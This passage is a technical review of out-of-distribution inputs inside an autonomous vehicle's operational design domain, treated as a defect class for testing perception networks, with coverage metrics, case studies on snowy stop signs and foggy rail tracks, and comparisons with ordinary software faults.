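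The dangerous combinations need not make up nine tenths of the total. Many combinations are implausible, and a detector that has learned cyclists and rain separately may cope with a cyclist in the rain. Classical engineering can often rely on this kind of interpolation. If a machine part survives a small force and a large one, a well-understood physical model covers the forces in between. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) explains why engineers can't rely on it in the same way for neural networks. The training samples are so sparse in a space of perhaps a million dimensions that one can hardly tell interpolation from extrapolation. Guérin and colleagues cite a related result, that even ordinary test images practically never lie in the convex hull of the training images, which is the set of all their weighted averages. By that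 standard, almost every new image is an extrapolation, including the many that a good detector gets right.

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies. One described sorting camera data by the conditions in the ODD, which shows where images are missing, but added that images of animals are hard to collect even when the ODD requires them. Another asked whether to define coverage of child pedestrians by bounding box size, surroundings or something else: "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" The ODD provides a count of children but doesn't specify the variety, so the engineer has to decide what is enough.

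### Corner cases, edge cases and other neighbours

Engineers often call any strange situation on the road a corner case or an edge case. BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body, defines an edge case as a rare but plausible value of one parameter, such as an extremely low temperature, and a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more parameter values. Kaakai and colleagues instead use "edge case" for a data point at which exactly one parameter is at the limit of the ODD.

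None of these definitions mentions the training data. A temperature of −25 °C may be an edge case for the fleet but well covered by the detector's training data if the manufacturer recorded for three winters in northern Norway. Common sights can also be OOD. If all the recording took place during school hours, the training data may contain hardly any groups of schoolchildren, although the cars will encounter them every weekday afternoon.

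Schmidt and colleagues redefine the corner case to take account of this. They object that existing schemes rest on examples that people find difficult. One of these schemes lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although, as they point out, the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. In their own definition, a newly observed image x with label y is a corner case if and only if

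P(x, y) ≈ 0,

where P is the empirical distribution of the training data. A pedestrian who runs out from behind a parked car is a corner case in many older schemes. For Schmidt and colleagues it need not be, if the training data contain such scenes. The situation is risky, but the right response is to drive slowly past parked cars, and a better detector would not supply that.

Schmidt and colleagues' definition of a corner case is very close to that of an in-ODD OOD input, but it does not refer to the ODD. A snowstorm that the manufacturer excluded is therefore as much a corner case as a costumed pedestrian whom the manufacturer promised to handle. Adding the requirement w ∈ C gives the narrower notion.

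They also divide corner cases into two types, much like the split between covariate shift and new classes. A covariate corner case, such as fog, affects the whole image, while a semantic one, such as an unknown animal, affects only part of it. The formulas for the semantic type are less convincing than the description. They require the affected part to have a probability near zero and the whole image to have a positive one, but a digital image can't be more probable than one of its parts. They also require the label to be improbable, which fits an unknown animal but not a person in a costume, whose label is still "person". The general condition P(x, y) ≈ 0 does cover the costume, and the division into types is best taken as a rough guide.

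Adversarial inputs are images that someone has altered to make a network fail. Guérin and colleagues distinguish them from other changes of appearance by their malicious intent. A sticker designed to hide a stop sign from a detector can produce an in-ODD OOD input, since the street is inside the ODD and no training image contained the sticker. But the frequency calculations above don't apply to it, because an attacker who finds a one-in-a-billion pattern that works can put it on every stop sign in town.

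Sensor faults are easier to separate. A loose camera mounting blurs images, and Hodge and colleagues list this among the causes of covariate shift. The blurred images are OOD, but they are not in-ODD OOD inputs, because the definition requires S to be working to specification. The distinction is useful because a mechanic can repair a camera but not a gap in the training data. However, Kaakai and colleagues include system health among the parameters of an ODD, and a manufacturer may promise operation with degraded equipment. If the promise covers one dirty lens, an unfamiliar image taken through that lens falls within the definition.

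The remaining kind of error is the ordinary in-distribution error. In Guérin and colleagues' tests, one network got 6.3% of the images in its standard test set wrong, which came from the same source as its training data. A detector makes this kind of error when it misses a pedestrian in a grey coat after training on thousands of such pedestrians. The consequences on the road may be just as bad as with the costume.

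### Three hard examples

Suppose a cyclist has fallen and is lying on the road beside the bicycle. The sample ODD includes cyclists, but every cyclist in the training data was upright. The image is familiar when described by the objects it contains but unfamiliar when described by their outlines. Schmidt and colleagues discuss the similar case of a known object in an unusual place. They conclude that it behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location and is not a corner case if the model doesn't. That is sensible, but it makes the definition depend on the model, when it was supposed to depend only on the data. It seems cleaner to fix the description in advance. Outline clearly matters to a detector that works from pixels, so the fallen cyclist is an in-ODD OOD input, and a detector that finds the cyclist anyway has generalised well.

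The second example is a three-wheeled delivery vehicle of a new design that goes on sale a year after the car's release. The ODD includes motor vehicles, so it includes the new design. When the first one drives into the city, the car starts to receive in-ODD OOD inputs, although nobody has changed its software or its ODD. Abrecht and colleagues call this distributional shift over time and mention fashion and new technology as sources. Conversely, Schmidt and colleagues point out that whatever developers add to the training set is no longer a corner case, so an input can be OOD for one software version and in distribution for the next. However, adding a single daytime photograph of the vehicle from the front does little to help a detector recognize it from behind at night.

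The last example is a child with an umbrella, half hidden behind a parked van at night in light rain. Each of these features is common, and the training data may well contain every pair of them, but not all of them together. In BSI's vocabulary this is a corner case, but it is less clearly OOD. A useful test is whether the features together create an appearance that the training data lack. Perhaps they do if the wet umbrella reflects a street lamp and covers the child's head and shoulders, but probably not if the child is plainly visible under it. A missing combination alone is too broad a test, because by the ten-attribute calculation it would make at least nine tenths of all combinations OOD after a million training scenes.

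### Choosing the threshold

All three answers depend on how one measures familiarity and where one sets the threshold. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) calls a data point OOD when its probability under the training data is below ε, but does not give ε a value. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for methods that detect OOD inputs, refers to samples with "arbitrarily small probability density". These descriptions settle extreme cases, such as a dinosaur for a network trained on street scenes, but not a photograph taken at dusk by a camera whose training images are all from the afternoon.

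Guérin and colleagues tested cases between the extremes by progressively brightening the test images in CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Their network's accuracy fell as the images became brighter.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

These figures don't show where the images leave the distribution. At factor 2 the network has lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy but is still right four times out of five. Requiring 90% accuracy puts the boundary before factor 2, while requiring only 50% puts it after factor 3. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training data themselves are unambiguously in distribution.

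One possible definition counts a set of images as OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a fixed level. This is unambiguous once the level is chosen, but it depends on the model and applies only to sets, not to single images. For one benchmark, two people independently labeled images as OOD, and only those on which both agreed were kept. Requiring agreement makes the labels more consistent, but images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for a network.

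Another problem with density is that its value depends on the units. Suppose the brightness b of the training images, as the camera stores it, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its density is then 1 everywhere, and with a threshold of 0.9 no image in that range is OOD. Cameras store roughly the square root of the amount of light, so the amount of light is roughly u = b², and its density is 1/(2b). This is 5 for a dark image with b = 0.1 and 0.5 for the brightest image. With the same threshold of 0.9, every image with b above about 0.56 is now OOD, even though the images are the same.

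An engineer can still give good reasons for choosing particular features and a particular threshold, such as that errors on pedestrians become intolerably frequent beyond it. A low ε leaves out inputs that are unfamiliar enough to cause trouble, while a high ε includes many that the detector handles correctly. Two competent teams with the same images and the same ODD could weigh these problems differently and produce different lists of in-ODD OOD inputs, so a count of such inputs means little unless the team also states its features and threshold.

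## Why such inputs are treated as a defect class

Testers can run only a limited number of tests, so they need to know where errors are more frequent than elsewhere. Two teams with different thresholds will list different out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs inside the ODD, but a tester can work with either list because the exact edge of the training distribution isn't needed for this purpose. Software testers have long chosen test cases where errors are more frequent, and defect-based testing makes the practice systematic.

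### Testing for likely mistakes

Programmers tend to repeat the same mistakes, such as dividing by a variable without checking that it isn't zero, or reading one element past the end of an array. An experienced tester therefore tries a zero and the last element early on. *Defect-based Quality Assurance with Defect Models* (Holling, 2016) reports a field study across several industries in which engineers estimated that about 20% of their test cases targeted known mistakes like these. They often ran such tests even when the test plan didn't require them. Defect-based testing puts this experience in writing so that the tests depend less on who does the testing.

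*Defect-Based Testing* (Pretschner, 2015) defines a good test case as one that reveals potential defects with good cost-effectiveness. Setting a divisor to zero is a good test even if the programmer remembered the check, because it targets a common mistake and takes almost no effort. Older textbooks defined a good test case as one that finds a fault, which would mean that a correct program has no good test cases, although anyone relying on the program would still want to test it.

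The method uses three terms:

- A defect class is a recurring kind of deviation from the specification, such as division by zero.
- A defect model describes one instance of the class precisely enough to divide the possible inputs into those that lead to incorrect behaviour and those that don't.
- A fitness function scores a test case by how well it challenges the system, for example by counting the errors it provokes.

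Holling uses a small calculation to show why it matters how a tester divides the inputs. Suppose a program has 100 inputs, eight of them cause a failure, and the tester can try two. If the tester picks both at random, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 0.08)² = 15.4%. The tester could instead split the inputs into two groups and try one from each. If each group has 50 inputs, four of them failing, the chance is still 15.4%. If one group consists of a single harmless input, the tester wastes a test on it and the chance falls to 8/99, or 8.1%. If one group consists of exactly the eight failing inputs, the tester is certain to see a failure. Splitting the inputs helps only when the tester has a good idea of where the failures are, and a defect model is a way of writing that idea down.

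### The argument for a new class

Sahu and Carlan list some defect classes that occur in all kinds of software: division by zero, null pointer dereferencing (following a reference that points to nothing), array index overflow, and "stuck-at-one", where a value remains 1 whatever the input. They add that testers can also define classes for a particular domain, and their example is "out of distribution (but within the Operational Design Domain (ODD))". They don't argue for this choice, but the argument it needs is fairly easy to reconstruct:

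1. The ODD states where the system should work.
2. A failure inside the ODD therefore departs from what the manufacturer intended.
3. These departures recur and have a common cause, which is that the training data lacked images of the relevant kind.
4. Testers can use this cause to search for test cases.

An ODD is defined for a driving feature as a whole, not for the detector within it. If the camera detector misses a pedestrian whom the lidar finds, the car may still behave as its manufacturer intended. Engineers therefore have to derive the detector's requirements from the car's, which is why Sahu and Carlan make system-level safety requirements a precondition of their method. Without that step, engineers can say that the car violated its specification, but not that the detector did.

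The requirement will also have to allow some misses, since no detector finds everything. Suppose it allows a sign recogniser to miss 5% of signs, and the recogniser misses 3% in clear weather and 30% in snow. If snow makes up 2% of the driving, it misses about 3.5% overall, so it meets the requirement on average despite failing badly in snow. Judging each condition separately seems closer to the meaning of an ODD, because a manufacturer that includes snow commits to the car working in snow. However, engineers can always divide conditions further, and no recogniser will stay under 5% for every combination of snow, dusk and faded paint. They have to decide how finely to divide the conditions before they can say which failures count as departures.

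### Is missing data the common cause?

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) present *nn-dependability-kit*, the open-source toolbox that Sahu and Carlan later used. They give a simple example of such a gap, in which developers collect data only in sunny weather for a vehicle that will also drive in snow. They point out that the root cause of a missed pedestrian can lie entirely in the data-driven process, with no hardware fault or programming error.

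One can test this by adding the missing images to the training data and checking whether the errors go away. *ACDC* (2021) describes a dataset of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night, and reports such a test. It compares a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network trained on normal scenes from Cityscapes with versions trained on each of the four conditions. The table gives mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap score for segmentation, in per cent. The middle column shows the best result from a network trained on a different adverse condition.

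| Tested on | Trained on normal scenes | Trained on another adverse condition | Trained on the same condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 45.7 | 65.2 (rain) | 68.7 |
| Night | 25.0 | 46.0 (rain) | 59.2 |
| Rain | 50.0 | 69.3 (snow) | 73.5 |
| Snow | 42.0 | 63.5 (rain) | 70.5 |

Training on snow raised the score in snow by 28.5 points, which strongly supports missing data as a cause. But training on rain alone raised the same score by 21.5 points. Rainy and snowy scenes may share useful features, such as dull light and wet roads. The four conditions also came from a different dataset than the normal scenes, so training on any of them probably made the network more familiar with that dataset's streets and cameras. A cautious estimate of the gain specific to snowy images is therefore the 7-point difference. The corresponding estimate for night images is 13.2 points.

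Two further results suggest that the problem lies in the training data rather than the network design. DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 55.3% across all conditions after training on the new dataset, while the best network trained only on other datasets scored 53.4%. HRNet, a newer network, scored 81.2% on Cityscapes and 74.8% on the new dataset after training on both. These scores are about as high as those from training on each dataset separately, so the network had enough capacity for the additional conditions.

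Adding training data doesn't always fix every weakness. Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020), in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, describe a detector for pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. Artificial noise reduced its confidence by 95% on average. The developers added noisy images to the training data and obtained two models, one more robust to weather effects and the other to sensor noise. They chose the second because sensor noise can affect cameras throughout the tunnel, whereas snow and haze affect only some cameras near the entrances and exits. The choice was reasonable, but it left the detector less robust than the other model to weather that some of the cameras will record.

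Errors due to insufficient learning, which Hodge and colleagues separate from gaps in the data, don't belong in this class.

### Searching for what is missing

A tester who is looking for division by zero can list every division in the source code. There is no equivalent list for missing training data, so testers begin with the conditions in the ODD and look for combinations that the data lack. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, define a measure for this called k-projection coverage. In its simplest form it is

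coverage = (k-way combinations of values present in the data) / (k-way combinations possible),

where each combination takes its values from k different conditions. For k = 2, this is pairwise coverage.

The toolbox paper works through an example with six photographs of a German motorway. The labels are weather (three values), day or night, inner or outer lane, curvature (three values), and dry or wet road. These give 72 full combinations, and six photographs can cover at most 8.3% of them. There are only 57 pairs of values, and the six photographs cover 32 of these, or 56%. The tool recommends that the next photograph show the inner lane of a dry road in a right-hand bend on a cloudy night. Seven of the ten pairs in that photograph would be new. Testers can also exclude impossible combinations, such as sunshine at night.

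The reduction grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions with three values each have 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. However, a dataset can contain every pair and still lack nearly all of the full combinations, as in the earlier calculation with ten attributes.

Sahu and Carlan object that one image is enough to cover a pair, so a critical scenario can count as covered with hardly any data. This objection applies only to the simple form of the measure above. In the full definition, experts can give each value a weight, and a pair is fully covered only if the data contain at least as many images of it as the product of its two weights. If an expert gives "snow" and "night" a weight of 10 each, full coverage requires at least 100 images of snowy nights.

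The measure also depends on correct labels. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) describes a process for designing urban driving datasets that includes deriving ODDs from selected scenarios, analysing an existing dataset, and planning new recordings to fill the gaps. The paper considers taking weather labels from Open-Meteo, a weather data service, but cautions that such data come from meteorological models and may not match what the vehicle experienced. If the weather model reports rain while the road is dry, the coverage calculation will count dry images as rainy.

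Even with perfect labels, this search finds only gaps that have a name, so a tester would not find the carnival costume this way. Knowing that missing data causes failures therefore helps testers less than knowing that division by zero does, because they can search the code for every place where a division by zero might occur.

### Is the input the defect?

This class of defect is named after the inputs that expose it, though the defect is in the car's perception system. If the system misreads a photograph of a snowy stop sign, nothing is wrong with the photograph. "Division by zero" is likewise named after the input that exposes the mistake, which is a missing check in the program.

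In *A generic fault model for quality assurance*, Pretschner, Holling and colleagues (2013) allow a fault model to describe a class by a transformation that makes a correct program incorrect, by a partition of the possible inputs, or by both. For division by zero, the transformation deletes the check, and the partition separates the inputs that then make the divisor zero from the rest. Holling's thesis gives "division-by-zero" as an example both of a class of faults, which are causes in the program, and of a class of failures, which are the resulting misbehaviour. The double meaning is therefore older than its use for learned components, and it does little harm as long as testers know which meaning they intend.

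The same construction works for a learned component if the transformation applies to the training data. For example, one model could be trained on data that covers the whole ODD, and a second on the same data with every snowy image removed. The gap in the data is responsible for the errors on inputs that the first model handles correctly and the second gets wrong. An OOD input inside the ODD is only a candidate for this set of inputs because, as Guérin and colleagues stress, a model can classify an unfamiliar image correctly.

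Learned perception differs from ordinary code in two important ways. First, nobody has a training set that covers the whole ODD, so the "correct program" at the start of the construction is hypothetical. Second, a programmer can add a missing check on one line without changing the rest of the code, whereas retraining on snowy images may change every parameter of the model, including those used in sunshine.

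It is also debatable whether the defect lies in the data or in the model. It is best understood as a mismatch between the training data and the ODD. A manufacturer could remove the defect without changing the data or the model by excluding snow from the ODD, because the same training photographs would then be adequate. Training carries the mismatch into the model, and the snowy photograph reveals it.

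Sahu and Carlan are looser about this. They define a software defect as "an error, a fault, or a failure", which merges the cause with its effects, and they call "out of distribution (but within the ODD)" a defect specific to training data, although the phrase describes an input. They also say a data defect class exists when the data miss the target value for some metric. By that definition, a dataset with 99% coverage is defective if the target is 100%, even if the model makes no mistakes. They also call some testing techniques, such as mutation testing, defect classes. Abrecht and colleagues avoid some of this confusion by using "safety concern" for the source of a functional insufficiency in a network, as distinct from the failures that may follow.

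### The four-step process

Sahu and Carlan want to build test sets that expose a component's weaknesses. They assume that the developers already have an initial test set, safety requirements for the system and a selection of metrics. The process then has four steps:

1. Choose a metric or method for the data, and identify the defect class it addresses.
2. Measure the metric, and collect new data points if the result misses the target.
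3. Score the new data points with a fitness function such as the FNR. If the points are effective, the component's measured performance will get worse at first.
4. Optionally, choose another metric and repeat, in order to reach other defect classes.

They call a test set "good" if it tests the component on problematic inputs and "adequate" if it uncovers defects from every safety-critical class the engineers have identified. Adequacy, like coverage, is therefore relative to a list, and a test set can be adequate even if it misses a class nobody has thought of. For untested inputs, they propose a runtime monitor that rejects untrusted data.

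Choosing new images by how badly the component handles them finds weaknesses efficiently, but the resulting test score is not a suitable estimate of performance on the road. If testers kept only the snowy signs that a recogniser misses, its false negative rate on them would be 100%, however well it copes with snow in general. Developers who follow the process need a second test set, drawn without regard to the component's errors, to support any claim about how often the component fails.

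The process calls for new data, for example from test tracks or real roads. In their two case studies, Sahu and Carlan altered existing images instead because they lacked the resources to collect new ones. They leave the question of whether synthetic test data are an acceptable substitute to further research.

### Stop signs in snow

The first case study concerns a component that recognises stop signs for an autonomous vehicle. Its ODD covers all weather conditions, all lighting and all sizes of sign. The images come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection of photographs of 43 types of sign. On the original images the FNR was 3.33%. Snow was missing from the scenario labels, so Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to the images, and the FNR rose to 32.6%. (Their text has it that the rate "dropped" to 32.6%, but a higher FNR is worse.)

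The component still recognised about two thirds of the snowy signs, but not every input in a defect class has to fail. Testers use the class to decide where to look for failures. Holling calls a defect model effective if the inputs it selects fail far more often than inputs overall, and here they fail about ten times as often. A tester has a 1 − (1 − 0.0333)¹⁰ = 29% chance of seeing at least one missed sign with ten of the original images, compared with 98% with ten snowy images.

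The comparison would be less favourable for a condition that the network tolerates. In the toolbox paper, Cheng and colleagues tested a network on the same benchmark. Artificial haze and fog barely reduced its confidence, but artificial snow reduced it considerably. All of these effects were worth testing because the benchmark photographs contain none of them in artificial form. Only the snow test revealed a weakness.

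*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) provides some evidence on whether artificial snow can stand in for real snow. It compares the scores of segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on artificially altered images with their scores on real images from the adverse-weather dataset described above. Across networks, the correlation between scores in artificial and real snow was 0.867, even though the two kinds of snow look different to people. This makes the stop-sign result more credible, although the networks were segmenting streets, not recognising signs. The high correlation also means only that networks that do well in artificial snow tend to do well in real snow. The two kinds of snow may reduce scores by different amounts, so the FNR in real snow could be well above or below 32.6%.

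Sahu and Carlan then added a runtime monitor. It records which neurons in a late layer of the network are active for familiar images and rejects a new image if its activation pattern is not in the record. On the snowy images that the monitor let through, the FNR was 7.9%. This figure is hard to interpret because they don't report how many images the monitor rejected.

The reported numbers imply a lower limit on how many images the monitor rejected. Out of 1,000 snowy signs, the component misses 326 and finds 674. For an FNR of 7.9%, the signs it finds must make up 92.1% of the images that remain after rejection. At most 674/0.921 ≈ 732 images can therefore remain, so the monitor must have rejected at least 268, or about 27%. In this most favourable case, the component would have missed the sign in every rejected image. The monitor could also have rejected 800 images, including 490 that the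 component had right, and the FNR on the remaining 200 could still be 7.9%. The car recognises no more signs than before in either case. The monitor only flags some images on which the component should not be trusted, which helps if the car has another way of finding the sign or can slow down in time.

An earlier test of this type of monitor shows how much the share can vary. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built such a monitor for stop signs from the same benchmark, without snow. They varied how many neurons could differ between a new pattern and the nearest recorded one.

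| Neurons allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that the network had wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. In that case, the strictest setting would have flagged 79 images and caught eight errors, while the most lenient would have flagged 11 and caught six. Sahu and Carlan do not say which setting they used.

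Sahu and Carlan also tried adversarial attacks, using the fast gradient sign method to compute small pixel changes that make the network classify other signs as stop signs. The attacks succeeded on 25.82% of images, and on about 22% of those that the monitor let through, so the monitor was of little use against them. The second figure appears in the text as a false negative rate of 22.4% and in the table as a false positive rate of 22.5%. False positive rate is presumably correct, since the attack makes the network report stop signs that aren't there. Sahu and Carlan advise checking whether such images could occur in the ODD.

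The most striking result in the case study, an FNR of 98.33%, comes from synthetic images that Sahu and Carlan made to produce neuron patterns missing from the test set. They don't show that a car could encounter such images, and there is reason to doubt it. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola (2021) examined three techniques for generating test inputs and found that all three produced a significant number of invalid ones, which can inflate measures of test coverage. A network can fail on meaningless images and still work as claimed within its ODD, so the 98.33%, unlike the result for snow, is not evidence about in-ODD OOD inputs.

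### Railway tracks in fog

The second case study uses a segmentation network that marks railway track for an autonomous train. Sahu and Carlan trained it on 4,200 images from RailSem19, a dataset of 8,500 views from trains and trams, and tested it on 1,000 others. The mIoU was 57.68%.

Sahu and Carlan then measured the coverage of pairs of labels and found 712 of 714, or 99.7%. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the figure did not account for fog. When they added artificial fog to all the test images, the mIoU fell to 43.87%.

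The loss of almost 14 points is the best illustration of the limits of coverage in the two case studies. The two missing pairs were unrelated to it. Even adding "fog" to the labels might not have raised much alarm. If fog could occur with 40 other labels, all 40 new pairs would be missing, but coverage would fall only to 712/754, or 94.4%. A coverage percentage doesn't measure how much the missing pairs matter, which is why Sahu and Carlan combine it with a fitness function.

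The size of the loss is less certain for fog than for snow. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.349 between performance in artificial fog and performance in real fog. Artificial frost, which covers the image with a semi-transparent frost pattern, predicted performance in real fog better, with a correlation of 0.680. The network may well have trouble in real fog, but the drop from 57.68% to 43.87% is poor evidence of how much.

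In a further test with random sensor noise, the mIoU fell from 57.89% to 4.93% according to the text, or 4.83% according to the table. Noise that severe may amount to a sensor fault, in which case the images are not OOD inputs inside the ODD. The tables also mention a "5-step process", but the text describes four steps. None of these discrepancies changes the direction of a result, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

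A more serious weakness is that coverage was measured on the test images, whereas the proposed defect class concerns training data. In both case studies, the gap in the training data is inferred from the test set's labels. This inference is plausible for RailSem19, since the training and test images came from the same collection. But Sahu and Carlan did not retrain either model on images of the missing weather, so their experiments show that artificial snow and fog cause errors, not that missing training images are the reason. The comparison of training conditions on real fog, rain, snow and night images is better evidence that missing training images cause errors, even though its normal scenes came from another dataset.

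## How these defects differ from ordinary software faults

Sahu and Carlan use the word "defect" both for a missing check in a program and for a missing kind of image in the training data. Engineers find and repair these two defects in very different ways. The usual vocabulary for comparing them comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which distinguishes faults, errors and failures.

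### Fault, error, failure

A failure occurs when the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. Many errors never lead to a failure, for instance because the program overwrites a wrong value before using it. If a component does fail, its failure counts as a fault in the larger system, so the chain continues upwards:

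fault → error → failure of the component → fault in the car → error → failure of the car.

Suppose a tracker looks up the stored track of each detected object. The lookup returns a pointer (the memory address of the track), or a null pointer if no track exists yet. The next line reads the track's speed, but the programmer forgot to check for a null pointer first.

Suppose a detector's training images contain thousands of lorries, all upright. The ODD includes motorways and motor vehicles. The vehicle then comes upon a lorry lying on its side across two lanes, with its roof towards the camera.

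| Stage | Unchecked null pointer | Overturned lorry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | The program lacks a check | The training images lack overturned lorries, and the detector's parameters reflect this |
| Activating input | An object that has no track yet | The camera image of the lorry on its side |
| Error | The program has a null pointer where it needs an address | The detector's confidence scores for the lorry are too low |
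| Failure of the component | The tracker crashes | The detector reports no box for the lorry |
| Effect on the car | Another program notices the crash and starts a fallback | The planner treats the lanes as clear, unless another sensor supplies the lorry |

The words "adjudged or hypothesized" leave some choice about what to call the fault. After a collision, one investigator might blame the missing images, while another might blame a requirement that mentioned lorries but not their possible positions, or the decision to rely on cameras alone. In the table, the fault is the mismatch between the training data and the ODD.

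The image of the lorry is what Avižienis and colleagues call an activation pattern, an input that makes a dormant fault active. They also recognise external faults, such as radiation that disturbs a circuit, but the lorry itself is not a fault because the manufacturer undertook to handle motor vehicles on this road.

### Specifications

A person can tell that a tracker should not crash without knowing what the tracker is for. But nobody can write a rule that decides, for every possible image, whether it contains a lorry, so developers of the detector use labelled examples and a statistical target instead.

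Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, derives such a target for stop signs on British roads. The analysis starts from a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, then takes into account how many detections the car needs before it reacts and its braking distance. The resulting target requires the detector to find stop signs, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres on the car's planned path.

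A single missed frame therefore does not violate the requirement. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 58 frames at ten frames per second, so the requirement allows about three misses per sign. However, if engineers calculate the 95% over all signs together, a detector can also meet it by finding 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth. The car would then drive through one stop sign in twenty, whereas it would stop every time if the misses were scattered at three per sign.

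Hawkins also requires the detector to reach its target score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. A detector that misses every sign in heavy fog would fail this requirement, but one that misses every sign with an unusual background might still pass, because backgrounds are not on the list.

Avižienis and colleagues define failure relative to a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, so a system can meet its written specification and still fail. In that case, the fault is in the specification. By this definition, a detector that misses the overturned lorry has failed, even if it met its statistical target. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable", though people rarely dispute that a crashed program has failed.

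### Locating the cause

When a program crashes because of a null pointer, a debugger can usually show the line that used it. For less obvious bugs, programmers can use spectrum-based fault localisation. They run many tests, record which statements each test executes, and rank the statements by how closely their execution is associated with failed tests.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) applies the same idea to neurons. The method ranks connected paths through a network, then constructs inputs that activate the most suspicious ones. On two collections of small images, the best version had a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for an earlier method that ranks single neurons.

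This is good evidence that some paths are associated with mistakes, but it doesn't locate the cause the way a line number does. The same neurons may also contribute to correct answers, so an engineer can't simply switch them off. For the overturned lorry, the cause lies in the training data. The closest thing to a line number would be a missing entry in an inventory of the images, and the inventory would have to record each lorry's position.

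### Noticing the failure

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure "signalled" if the system detects the loss of service and issues a warning. A crashed tracker is easy to detect because it stops sending data. The detector in the lorry example sends an empty list of boxes, on time and in the correct format. This is also the correct output for an empty road, so the failure is unsignalled.

Ordinary software can fail silently too. A program that converts a distance from feet to metres twice still outputs a plausible number. Crashes are easy to notice, so comparing the detector only with crashes exaggerates the difference. Programmers can catch some silent failures with simple checks, such as rejecting a lorry speed of 900 km/h. A missing detection box is harder to check for because lanes are empty most of the time.

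### Code coverage

Testers measure how much of a program their tests execute. One measure is branch coverage, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) defines as the percentage of branches in a program's control flow that a test executes. An if-statement has two branches, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false.

A typical detection network performs much the same additions and multiplications on every image, only with different numbers. One photograph of an empty road may therefore execute nearly all of this code, and testers could report almost complete branch coverage without having tested the detector on any images of lorries.

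Branch coverage may not reveal the null pointer either. The lines that look up the track and read its speed contain no if-statement, so one test with an existing track executes both. But a programmer or a static analysis tool can still see from the source code that the program uses the pointer without checking it. Nothing in the detector's source code shows how it will handle an overturned lorry.

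Researchers have proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. Nakajima (2019), in *Distortion and Faults in Machine Learning Software*, gives the formula

neuron coverage = activated neurons / total neurons,

where a neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose that images of upright lorries activate 190 of a layer's 200 neurons, for a coverage of 95%. An overturned lorry could activate some of the same 190 neurons in a combination that no earlier image produced. The coverage would stay at 95%, although the detector had never been tested on anything like this image.

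### Repair and its side effects

A programmer can repair the tracker with one line that skips objects without a track. To repair the detector, the team has to find or stage overturned lorries, photograph them from many angles, label the images, retrain the detector and test it again. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a clause on retraining, revalidating, reapproving and redeploying models already in use.

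Hawkins gives examples of repairs to a dataset of about 52,000 German images covering 43 classes of traffic sign. The dataset had too few images with heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones. It also had too few images of warning signs for particular wild animals, so they merged those classes into one. This balanced the dataset, but the detector can no longer tell one animal warning from another. That is acceptable only if the car should respond to all of them in the same way.

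Hawkins also requires data for each viable combination of the listed conditions. Four levels of rain, four of fog, four of glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage make

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

For 43 classes of sign, that would be 74,304 combinations, more than the number of images. Merging classes and excluding impossible combinations reduces the number, but the dataset would still have few images per combination.

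A manufacturer can also reduce the risk without retraining. The measures in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), include changing the system, restricting the function and handing over authority. For example, a manufacturer could add a radar that detects large obstacles or lower the car's speed where its view ahead is limited. Either might protect the car from many kinds of unfamiliar obstacles, whereas retraining on 500 images of overturned lorries would mainly help it detect other overturned lorries.

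Any repair can break something else. With ordinary code, a programmer can often trace which parts of the program depend on the changed line. Engineers can't do this after retraining a detector, so they have to check everything it used to do correctly.

Engineers can make this check by comparing the old and new detectors object by object. A better average score is not enough, because the new detector may still miss objects that the old one found. Suppose the old detector misses 500 of 10,000 lorries in a test set and the new one misses 480. The new detector may have found 220 that the old one missed and missed 200 that the old one found. If most of those 200 are timber lorries, the repair has replaced one cluster of failures with another.

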